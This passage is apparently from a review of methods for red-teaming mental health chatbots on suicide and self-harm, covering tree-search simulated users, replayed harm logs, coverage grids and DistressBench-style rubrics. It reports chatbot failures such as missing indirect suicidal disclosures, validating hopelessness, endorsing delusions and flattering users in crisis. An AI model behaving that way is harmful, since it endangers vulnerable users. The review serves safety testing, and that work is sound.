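A simulated user who follows a persona may have hundreds of uneventful conversations before one goes wrong. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find the failures faster. Chess and Go programs use related methods to decide which moves to examine more closely.

The conversation branches at every turn, when the simulated user can take one of six general directions, such as becoming more distressed or carrying on as before. The program follows a branch and uses a detector to check for failures. Each failure earns points according to its clinical severity, and the program credits those points to the choices that led to it. In later rounds, it mostly follows promising branches but sometimes tries a neglected one in case that leads to a worse failure. It can also go back to an earlier message and try another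 direction, whereas a human role player can't forget what the chatbot has just said.

With the same amount of computation, the search found 67 distinct paths to failure, while random exploration found 29. The search also needed about half as many rounds to find a missed crisis (152 on average, compared with 312).

Chandra and colleagues tested three small open mental health chatbots. In response to 50 direct statements of crisis, they gave suitable resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. But all three missed crises when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. This failure accounted for 15 of the 67 paths. The most common failure, with 19 paths, was to keep validating a user's hopelessness without offering any other view.

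The count of 67 does not measure how often these chatbots fail, because the program was looking for failures. It also depends on the detector, which was right 82% of the time when it reported a missed crisis in a set of labelled examples. Its precision on the 67 paths may be lower, because a search that is rewarded by a detector tends to find the detector's mistakes as well as the chatbot's. Three mental health practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed in 10 of them on whether there was cause for concern. The chatbots were also far weaker than today's leading models, so the result shows what a test with only direct statements can miss, but not how current products would perform.

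A search can also keep finding the same easy failure. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a grid of 28 cells. Each cell combines one of seven kinds of harm, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence, with one of four roles, such as starting the harm or going along with it. The program keeps the worst conversation for each cell and tries to replace it with a worse one.

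With only the opening prompts written for each cell, the attack success rate was between 53% and 87%, depending on the model. After up to five rounds of rewriting, it was above 91% for all eight models. Restricting the test to a single exchange cut the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 98% to 16%, which is strong evidence that single-message tests miss failures that a longer exchange can produce.

The success rates need more cautious interpretation. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, six independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, so a high rate partly reflects how many times the program tried. Lee and colleagues also count anything rated level 2 or higher on a five-level severity scale as a success. In one level 2 example, a counsellor gently asks a client who feels excluded at work whether there might be another explanation, which many therapists would consider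 a reasonable question. Most of the 28 cells concern poor counselling in general, not suicide or self-harm in particular.

In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that endorse a harmful belief while trying to be empathetic. The team, mostly from Monash University, built simulated clients from counselling dialogues and let them change their approach when a chatbot resisted. Across eight models, the clients drew out this failure in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for the best of four general-purpose attack methods. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, gave some kind of unsafe reply in 71% of cases, so the weakness wasn't confined to small or old models.

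### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of an invented user. Its 589 conversation histories were selected from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm connected with their use of chatbots. These people had experienced delusions, and most of the 16 behaviours that the researchers look for concern delusions, flattery or romantic attachment. Only a few concern self-harm or violence, so the paper mainly demonstrates a method that a suicide test could use.

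The tested model receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply and throw it away. For the next test, they return to the original log and add the reply the person really received, followed by the person's next message. The user therefore never reacts to the tested model, even if it says something that would have changed the person's mind.

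This design tests whether a model can recover a conversation that another chatbot has already mishandled. That ability matters because people may continue an old conversation after a company has replaced the model behind it. The design can't show whether the tested model would have let the conversation get that bad.

All the models tested endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had. But Moore and colleagues had picked the logs because they contained harmful replies, so some improvement was likely with any model. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviours in only 50% of its new replies, compared with 86% in the logs. The test also lacked the memory and system prompts that the original products may have used, so it may underestimate how often models endorse delusions in practice.

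The main set uses histories of up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that safeguards weaken over long conversations. However, only some logs were long enough for this test, and those conversations may have been harder to begin with.

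Privacy makes the method difficult to share. Eight researchers checked the short histories by hand for identifying details, but the team judged that it couldn't reliably anonymise the long ones, so it doesn't release them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the part of the study most relevant to self-harm. The anonymising software also replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which might help a model detect that it is being tested.

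### Are simulated users too agreeable and too articulate?

Language models learn to be polite, clear and helpful, but people in crisis often are not. A model playing the user may describe feelings in complete sentences, which gives a safeguard more to detect. It may also accept every suggestion, so the test never shows how the chatbot responds when a user refuses one. A chatbot could pass such a test and still respond badly to a teenager who types four words and changes the subject.

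Simulated users do not always write like real people. Early ones in VERA-MH wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their own state of mind between asterisks. Nine people with psychology or nursing backgrounds reviewed 30 of Steenstra and colleagues' transcripts. One compared a simulated patient's language to "a dramatic Disney movie", and another said the patient and the chatbot got stuck in an argument made of metaphors.

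Xu and colleagues' evidence on the other side is weaker than it looks. Reviewers with clinical experience judged messages from the study's simulated clients more realistic than the alternatives in 27 of 28 comparisons (96.4%). But the alternatives came from other attack methods, some of which made no attempt to sound like a patient. The researchers also cite the messages' low perplexity, which means that the wording was easy for a language model to predict. Low perplexity indicates fluency, but detectors of AI-written text often treat it as a sign of machine writing, and people in distress may well write less predictably.

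Other evidence suggests that simulated users' agreeableness, at least, can be fixed. When Belli and colleagues told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot stopped giving them anything useful, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Reviewers in Steenstra and colleagues' study rated the simulated patients 3.77 out of 5 for overall realism, and praised those that rejected help, deflected questions or contradicted themselves. SIM-VAIL's simulated users, which try to provoke bad replies, are more likely to be too persistent than too agreeable.

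VERA-MH's developers had poor control over how much their simulated users revealed, but the users did not consistently say too much. When their disclosure differed from the instructions, clinicians rated it as more open than intended in 51% of cases and less open in 49%.

The clinicians' ratings may also be too harsh. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians are probably most familiar with talk therapy, and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot. One of Steenstra and colleagues' reviewers thought even the dramatic language was more plausible in text, where people feel freer to be poetic about their pain.

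A better test would mix simulated conversations with real ones and ask clinicians to tell them apart. None of these studies did that, though Transluce came closer by using patterns from real chats.

The objection that simulated users differ from real ones holds up well for writing style and less well for behaviour. It also gives more reason to doubt a pass than a failure, because a chatbot that recognises a risk in well-written paragraphs may still miss it in a fragment. If the chatbot encourages a simulated user to give up, it has still produced that reply, and a developer should want to know why. Testers can reduce the problem by requiring short messages, abrupt exits and changes of subject, and by having someone check that the finished conversations contain them.

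### The welfare of human testers

A clinician who plays a suicidal person has to imagine that person's state of mind in enough detail to write as them, and may then read replies that encourage suicidal thoughts. This may be distressing even though, as Steenstra and colleagues rightly note, it doesn't reproduce what happens to a patient. Some testers will have lost a patient or a relative to suicide, or will have had suicidal thoughts themselves. These testers could make the role play more realistic, but they may also be the most at risk of being harmed by it.

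Simulated users spare people from having to play the user, but people still have to read the conversations. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians each read dozens of them, and in Moore and colleagues' study, researchers read the private messages of real people who had come to harm. Automated search can make the reading more distressing, because it looks for the most harmful conversations it can find and someone has to confirm that they are harmful.

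Bentley and colleagues gave raters access to the company's usual mental health support and, afterwards, a summary of the findings, which is a reasonable minimum. A careful team would also let people decline a case without giving a reason, limit how much of this material each person handles in a day, and mix in harmless conversations, which the test needs anyway to measure false alarms. It would also make sense to leave the explicit cases to simulated users and save clinicians for the subtle ones, where their judgement helps most and where VERA-MH's simulated users were least reliable.

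## What should an adversarial test suite cover?

A test suite is a stored set of test cases, each with an expected result. Its designer has to decide which differences between conversations matter and include them in the suite. A team can use the methods in the previous section to produce as many conversations as it can pay for, but a thousand conversations with adults who state their distress plainly in English don't show how a chatbot would respond to a teenager who hints at it in Arabic.

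### Tests of one ability at a time

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows functional testing from software engineering. The tester picks one ability, writes inputs that require it and states in advance what the output should be. At the time, researchers mostly judged such software by its accuracy on examples held back from its training data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues argued that these examples often share the training data's biases, and that a single score doesn't show where a program fails.

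CheckList uses three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should shift the output in a known direction and checks that it does. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on programs that classify text as positive or negative. When they replaced one place name with another in tweets about airlines, Google's program classified 20.8% of them differently. When they added an insult, it rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

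All three kinds of test suit crisis-detection safeguards. A plain statement of suicidal thoughts should always bring a question about the user's safety (minimum functionality). Misspelling it shouldn't change that (invariance). Mentioning a plan should make the response more urgent (directional). The last two are more practical because clinicians only have to agree on how two replies should compare, not on the ideal reply.

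Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate-speech detectors in *HateCheck*. After interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, they wrote 29 functional tests. Eighteen contain hateful text, and 11 contain harmless text that differs as little as possible from a hateful example. Perspective, a detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of plain expressions of hatred but correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless sentences that negated a hateful one. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, classified 96.2% of the negated sentences correctly but caught only 7.9% of the plain hatred. It seems to have passed the harmless tests mostly by flagging very little. The two products need opposite fixes, which their makers could not have learned from a single accuracy score.

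HateCheck leaves out humour and other cases where people disagree about the right label. A crisis suite has to include ambiguous messages, because many people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm that way. For these messages, the suite can specify how the chatbot should respond instead of assigning a label. Clinicians who disagree about whether a message indicates risk may still agree that the chatbot should ask what the person meant.

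### The coverage grid

A coverage grid lists the ways test conversations can differ. A suite that left out any axis below would miss a particular failure.

| Axis | Example values | A failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Layer under test | Classifier, chatbot's reply, banner or alert | The chatbot recognises the danger but no banner appears |
| Type of risk | Suicide, NSSI | Good replies about suicide, harmful ones about self-injury |
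| Severity | Passive wish to be dead, active thoughts, plan, attempt | The same stock reply at every level |
| Explicitness | Plain statement, hint, circumstances only | Only plain statements get a response |
| Wording | Standard, misspelt, slang, coded | A spelling mistake turns off the safeguard |
| Stated purpose | None, research, fiction, a friend's problem, a practical task | A pretext cancels an earlier disclosure |
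| Number of turns | One, ten, a hundred | An early disclosure loses its influence |
| Age | Younger teenager, older teenager, adult | A child gets a reply written for an adult |
| Language and dialect | English, Arabic, Hindi, regional varieties | The safeguard works only in standard English |
| Product setting | Logged-in app, logged-out app, voice mode | A protection exists in only one version |

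In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues counted a failure only when neither the classifier's banner nor the chatbot's reply gave the user crisis resources. This end-to-end measure shows what the user received, but a developer also needs separate results for each layer to know what to repair.

*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support family caregivers, separates explicit from masked signs of crisis. Four models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit signs and 13.8% of masked ones. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58.3% and 31.2%. These models are now old, and the results rest on 17 scenarios and an LLM judge's provisional ratings. Detection of explicit signs was also far lower than in most other tests, so the standard may have been unusually strict. The gap between explicit and masked detection is more informative than either rate because it appeared in every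 model.

A test suite should include both accounts that belong to a teenager and accounts that say nothing about age but whose users mention homework or a school counsellor. A product could apply its teenage protections perfectly in the first case and never in the second.

### Why each risk case needs a harmless twin

A program that raises an alarm at every message gets a perfect score on a suite that contains only risk cases, like Song and colleagues' set of implicit posts. A developer who tunes a product to such a suite will make it more and more sensitive, and the results won't show that anything is wrong.

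Similarly, a model in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) labelled every test case as at risk. This gave it a recall of 100% but an accuracy of 52%, the share of test cases that really were at risk.

The remedy is to pair each risk case with a harmless look-alike that shares its subject and much of its wording.

| Look-alike | The risk case | The harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
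| Metaphor | A user says work has left them wishing they were dead | A user says a deadline is killing them |
| Past crisis | A user says the feelings from before an old attempt are back | A user asks how to tell a new partner about an old attempt |
| Grief | A user wants to join a brother who died by suicide | A user asks how to explain the brother's death to their children |
| Professional's question | A nurse has begun to have the thoughts that patients describe | A nurse asks how to raise the subject with a patient |

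The strictest way to score a pair is to require the right result on both halves. A system that always raises an alarm, or never does, then scores zero. One that guesses at random on each half passes a quarter of the pairs on average, and one that is right 90% of the time on each half passes 81% if its errors are independent.

"Harmless" here means only that the message shows no current sign of danger. A past attempt is a recognised risk factor, and a bereaved person may be struggling too. The chatbot can answer the question about the children and then ask how the user is coping, but it shouldn't refuse to answer or alert the user's trusted contact. The expected result therefore has to list what each layer may do.

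Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can cause false alarms on such messages. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how most of the words in harmful training requests are innocent, but the model learns to associate all of them with harm. The innocent wording can then trigger a refusal even without the harmful phrase. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) found a related pattern when a language model labelled social media posts. The model wrongly counted awareness campaigns, metaphors, jokes and stories about other people as disclosures of mental health problems. For suicidal thoughts, the main danger was that it would miss indirect disclosures. A suite needs both halves of each pair to detect both kinds of error.

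Harmless test cases add little if they are too easy to tell apart from crises. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by their employer, the health technology company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter caught 99% of crises and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the harmless messages. But the harmless half covered topics such as billing, appointments and diet, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly. On the suicide and self-harm messages from a general content-safety dataset, the filter still caught 98% of crises but flagged 14.1% of the harmless messages.

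If 2% of a real product's messages came from people in crisis, the first result implies that 72% of the filter's alarms would be correct, while the second implies about 12%, or one in eight. The harmless messages that such a product receives probably lie between the two sets, since most have nothing to do with suicide.

### Which crises to include

Two recent benchmarks define a mental health crisis quite differently and test different things. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could label Reddit posts the same way clinicians had. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) mainly tested how chatbots reply.

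| | CRADLE Bench | Between Help and Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in common | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm |
| Other categories | Rape, sexual harassment, domestic violence, child abuse | Anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking |
| Severity | Passive or active suicidal thoughts | No separate levels |
| Time | Ongoing or past | No distinction |
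| Test material | 600 posts | 2,044 messages from 12 public datasets |

CRADLE's extra categories are mostly things that other people do to the user, while those in *Between Help and Harm* are the user's own states and impulses. A suite for suicide and self-harm doesn't need a full set of tests for each of these categories, but it should include some cases that combine them with suicide or self-harm. About 10% of CRADLE's test posts have more than one label. An important case for testing parental alerts is a teenager who discloses both suicidal thoughts and abuse by a parent, because the alert could go to the abuser.

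Of the 15 models that Byun and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, each assigning exactly the right labels to about 82% of posts. The smallest Llama model scored 50%, and a majority vote of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.5%. The leading models' scores may be slightly too high, because a psychologist rechecked the human labels only where GPT and Claude had disagreed with them, and so would have missed any mistakes that the models shared with the annotators.

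The scores for each label are much more informative than the total. GPT-5's F1 was 0.90 for ongoing self-harm and 0.70 for past self-harm, and Claude and Gemini had similar gaps. Only 30 posts involved past self-harm, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-5 also gave a crisis label to about 12% of the posts that clinicians had marked as no crisis, and Gemini to about 18%. These posts came from forums about crises and mental health, so they are good look-alikes for crisis posts.

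Gemini's results also show that one layer can interfere with another. Google's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts, so the model returned no label for them. Counting these as errors lowers Gemini's recall from 88.4% to 85.7%. A team that tested the model with the filter off would not have found this problem.

CRADLE's annotators labelled only what posters said about themselves, so a post about a friend in danger counts as no crisis. That rule is sensible for classifying posts but would be wrong for a chatbot, because some teenagers ask about a "friend" when they mean themselves. A chatbot that gently checked would be raising a false alarm under this rule.

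*Between Help and Harm* collected three replies to each message from five models, and an LLM judge rated them from 1 (harmful) to 5. Harmful replies were rare overall, from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, but 60% of the messages involved no crisis. On self-harm alone, Grok's rate was 17.5%, compared with 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and under 1.2% for GPT-5 nano. Self-harm was the worst category across the models, followed by suicidal thoughts. All five models had trouble with requests for information in which the user never stated an intention, and sometimes answered them neutrally and factually.

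Some categories are too small to support firm conclusions. Only 19 messages involved risk-taking, which gives 57 replies per model, so Grok's 14% harmful rate there comes from eight harmful replies. Experts also disagreed about how to categorize messages. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time.

Neither benchmark divides suicide and self-harm very finely. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, use 23 subcategories for those two subjects alone.

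### Severity as well as presence

A safeguard can detect danger and still misjudge its severity. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested this on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist rated each post at one of four levels: a mention of suicide without personal risk, passive suicidal thoughts, active thoughts with signs of preparation or urgency, and an attempt or imminent danger.

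They then ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation API, which scores text for harmful content. The API's F1 for high risk was 0.860 when they merged the levels into low and high risk, but its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each level) was only 0.395 when they kept all four levels separate. It tended to assign posts to the top level, including 69 of the 123 posts from the level below and 21 of the 54 with passive thoughts.

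Even 0.860 is less impressive than it sounds, because about 65% of the posts were high risk and a program that called every post high risk would have an F1 of 0.79. Krishnan and colleagues rightly warn that their figure isn't a detection score, because every post came from a forum about suicide. They also tested the API on 405 sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which made no reference to suicide, and its high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Calling every sentence high risk would have scored 0.50, so the API must have missed some high-risk sentences and rated some harmless ones too high.

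Claude Haiku 4.5, given a prompt that defined the levels in clinical terms, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 on the Reddit posts. This was better than the API's score but still not good, and the model's high-risk F1 was slightly below the API's. The comparison also favours the prompted models, because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts had written both the definitions and the prompt. OpenAI didn't design the API to grade severity, and the researchers set its cut-off points by hand.

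Still, a product that relies on such a score can't match its response to the danger. Passive thoughts call for conversation and a safety plan, while an attempt in progress calls for emergency help. Treating everyone as an emergency could frighten people away from disclosing and could overwhelm the reviewers who decide whether to contact someone. A suite should therefore test for overreaction at the lower levels as well as underreaction at the higher ones.

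### Choosing from a grid too large to run

Each new axis multiplies the number of combinations. In an invented example, a team chooses three layers, two types of risk, four severities, three degrees of explicitness, four kinds of wording, five stated purposes, three lengths, three age groups, six languages and three product settings. That makes 233,280 combinations, and a seventh language would add another 38,880. With six languages, adding a harmless twin for each combination and running every test ten times, to allow for varying replies, brings the total to nearly 4.7 million conversations. At 50 cents each, they would cost $2.3 million.

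The team can cut this down with pairwise coverage, a method from software testing. The suite includes every pair of values from different axes at least once, rather than every full combination. Hindi has to appear with fiction in some test, and fiction with a hundred-turn conversation, but the three needn't appear together. The example has 577 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them. The suite needs at least 30 tests, because six languages and five purposes make 30 pairs and each test can cover only one of those. Software can usually get close to that minimum, and the team allows for 40 tests.

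Pairwise coverage works well when a failure depends on one or two conditions. The missing banner for Ash's user with the private symbols, for example, depended on coded wording and the classifier. But a pretext that works only on a teenager's account late in a long conversation depends on three conditions, and the list could easily omit that combination. For the two highest severities, the team therefore runs every combination of explicitness, purpose and length, which makes 90 cases, varying the other axes across them. It also adds 20 cases based on known failures.

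| Part of the suite | Cases | Runs of each | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise list | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| High-severity cases | 90 | 30 | 2,700 |
| Known failures | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless twins | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Total | 300 | | 4,800 |

High-severity cases get more runs because rare failures matter most in those cases. If a chatbot fails a case one time in ten, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the failure and 30 runs have a 96% chance. The suite costs $2,400, about a thousandth of the full grid's price. The team could save more by testing in the finished app, where one conversation can show how several layers behave.

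The total number of cases is a poor measure of coverage. HateCheck began with 3,901 cases, but 3,495 of them came from 460 templates with different words filled in. Templates are useful for invariance tests, which need near-identical inputs. In other tests, a hundred versions of one sentence mostly test the same thing. A large suite can also be based on very few people. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) started with the chat histories of 22 people. Varying their tone and knowledge of health produced 1,584 personas, and using three types of crisis and three versions of each simulation brought the total to 14,256.

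### Languages, voices and memory

CRADLE Bench, *Between Help and Harm*, *Beyond the Flag*, DistressBench and Verily's dataset are all in English. Work in other languages exists but is harder to use for testing chatbots. Wang and colleagues share their Chinese group chats only with accredited mental health and suicide-prevention institutions, which protects the people in the chats but excludes most testers. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* covers calls between people, in Levantine Arabic. It found that translating the calls into English can preserve a classifier's performance. This would let testers reuse English tools, but the result needs to be confirmed on other data.

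*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested general safety in 12 South Asian languages and found that verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This appears to mean agreement in all 12, which is a demanding standard. A model with an 84% chance of giving its usual verdict in each language, independently of the others, would score about the same. The inconsistency is still serious. Some models refused harmless requests in less widely used scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe replies.

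A test suite in another language needs more than translated English tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) had to drop some tests because most of its languages had no equivalent expressions, and to redesign its spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Metaphors for despair probably need adapting too. The expected results also have to change, for example to require local helplines. The chatbots in *Between Help and Harm* commonly gave American helplines, although the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. Dialects within a language need their own invariance tests, but these benchmarks don't report results by dialect.

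Voice adds information that a transcript lacks. A user may say "I'm fine" while crying. In the examples published with *ParaBridge* (2026), a speech model without extra guidance largely ignored a child's voice or an upset tone. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares a model's responses to 290 requests in voices of different apparent ages and sexes. This is an invariance test if the difference in voice shouldn't affect the response, and a directional test if it should. Both papers concern safety in general. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) addresses crises and adds notes on features such as a trembling voice to transcripts of hotline calls, but it assesses callers, not a chatbot. A suite could combine these ideas by having an actor record the same ambiguous sentence calmly and in tears, then checking whether the chatbot asks a question after the tearful version.

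Researchers have only recently begun to study memory across sessions. Min and colleagues simulated 60 sessions between each persona and an assistant with memory, and in most versions inserted a crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant often recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it frequently left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up on the crisis. Evaluators judging each reply separately would probably have missed these omissions, because noticing them requires knowing what happened before.

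Memory can also weaken a safeguard. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes cases in which an assistant remembers its own earlier reassurance and uses it to play down symptoms that have since worsened. A tester could send the same worrying message to an assistant that remembers a cheerful earlier session and to one with no memory, then check whether the first responds with less concern.

Min and colleagues measured the timing and completeness of support, not detection. Their study doesn't show whether an assistant would connect hints from two sessions a week apart, which OpenAI designed its safety summaries to do.

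## How should a test conversation be scored?

The simplest way to score a test conversation is a binary judgement of whether the chatbot refused a dangerous request. The alternative is a rubric with separate criteria for whether the reply recognised the risk, avoided harm, calmed the situation and led the user to human help. A rubric is closer to what chatbot makers say they want. OpenAI, for example, says it wants ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate and guide people towards professional care.

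Suppose a user says they plan to end their life and asks for dangerous information. A bare refusal reads, in full, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A supportive refusal also withholds the information, but it names the danger, gives a crisis number and offers to help the user write to their sister. A mixed reply does all of that, suggests a way to get through the next hour, and then supplies the information. An invented rubric would score them like this:

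| Criterion | Weight | Bare refusal | Supportive refusal | Mixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the suicidal intent | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no dangerous information | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggests a way to ease the distress | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Leads to human help | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric score | | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Binary score | | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The binary score gives the two refusals the same result, although one of them offers a suicidal person no help. The rubric distinguishes them, but it also ranks the mixed reply above the bare refusal, because points for warmth and a crisis number offset the dangerous information. Few clinicians would accept that trade. A reply that fails the harm criterion should fail outright, whatever its other points.

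Refusing can also be a mistake. If the user had asked only for help telling their sister, a test that rewards refusal would pass a chatbot that refused to help.

### DistressBench

Rein and colleagues at the company Scale AI built DistressBench from 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all of the other 419. Each conversation has its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 20, for a total of 6,901 criteria. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more.

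The tested model answers every message, but three LLM judges grade only its final reply, deciding each criterion by majority vote. The score for a conversation is

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. For the supportive refusal above, S = (15 + 20 + 15) / 60 = 83%. Each model goes through all the conversations three times, and its overall score is the average.

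Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models tested, at 88.4%. The median score was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians had edited using the rubric scored 98.7%, so the criteria can be met, though clinicians working without the rubric might score lower. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
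|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at leaving out what a reply shouldn't contain and much worse at doing what it should, which a test of refusals would not have revealed. The bottom row matters less than it seems to, because the drafting prompt put a disclaimer criterion in every rubric, clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight, and dropping them left the ranking unchanged. The figure for harmful content is more concerning. Rein and colleagues call that dimension saturated because no model does much better than the others, but the median model still lost 5.5% of the weight on it.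 DistressBench also has no gate, so with a typical rubric, whose weights add up to 120, a reply could fail a criterion with the maximum weight of 20 and still score 83%.

The best-known result is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, its final reply lacked at least one resource action the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. Even Muse Spark 1.2 left one out 15.9% of the time.

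The 35.3% mostly reflects vague or incomplete guidance. In a random sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% included some encouragement to seek human help, and 82% included it in the final reply. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help, which implies about 2% of all fully recognised conversations.

Recognizing the risk also did little by itself in a test with simulated teenagers. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the saved reasoning that nine models produced before replying. The judge failed 66% of replies when the reasoning didn't identify the risk, and still failed 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan every required action. The rate fell to 14% when the reasoning included a full plan, although those may have been easier cases.

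It is debatable whether every missing action is a mistake. When a model in SAFE-Teen deliberately skipped a required step, the stated reason was nearly always that the teenager had already refused help. As the first section noted, some people who had used chatbots in a crisis found helpline referrals distressing, so repeating a number the user has rejected may not be good care. Dropping the subject is also poor care, so a well-written criterion would require the chatbot to suggest another source of help, such as a relative or a text service.

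### How the rubric shapes the ranking

Longer replies tend to score higher on DistressBench (r = 0.43 among replies to the same conversation), because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. A statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a safety plan takes space, but the score also doesn't account for the possibility that someone in crisis may not read 747 words.

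A conversation's score also depends on how the test treats empty replies. DistressBench gives them zero, while a test of refusals would pass them. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts overall, including 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter behind these empty replies belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, so people who use the Claude app may never encounter it.

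*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used a different rubric to test 125 configurations of 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for handling risk, 96.1 out of 100, compared with 69.4% on DistressBench. The empty replies explain part of the difference, since its DistressBench score rises to 75.3% without them.

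The rubrics explain some of the remaining difference between K-Bench and DistressBench scores. K-Bench's combined score covers clinical judgement, where the configurations averaged 99.8, and how well the chatbot explores the risk, where they averaged 79.9. It excludes items the conversation never reached, so a chatbot that asks careful questions for 20 turns loses no points if it never gets to a safety plan. On DistressBench, the same chatbot would lose points for every resource it didn't offer. Neither score is wrong, but a developer who quotes one should say which behaviours it covers.

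### Scoring more than one reply

Models scored 68.5% on DistressBench's multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on its single-turn ones. That doesn't prove models get worse as a conversation continues, because the multi-turn cases may be harder or have stricter rubrics.

Grading only the final reply may also contribute. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample of 200, the chatbot pointed to human help earlier but not in its final reply. Rein and colleagues argue that the final reply is the one the user receives, but the user can still read the earlier ones. This rule is harder to defend when scoring harm, because it would miss a dangerous first answer if the final one was careful. A better rule would fail the conversation if any reply was harmful and judge support by everything the user had received by the end.

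DistressBench also includes 20 much longer transcripts, in which human red-teamers held conversations of about 40 exchanges with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement during a crisis. The testers were trying to cause failures in a single small model, so their results don't give a failure rate for chatbots in general. Each label covers a whole transcript, so it doesn't show when the safeguard first failed.

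Finding that moment is very hard. When three clinicians rated individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and Rein and colleagues discarded the ratings. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which used simulated audits similar to SIM-VAIL's, found somewhat better agreement among 27 clinicians, but two clinicians' ratings of the same turn still correlated at only 0.41. These ratings are too unreliable to support a claim that a chatbot "went wrong at turn 12". Testers can more safely record when a specific event happened, such as the first question about suicide or the first mention of a helpline.

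### Agreement between judges and clinicians

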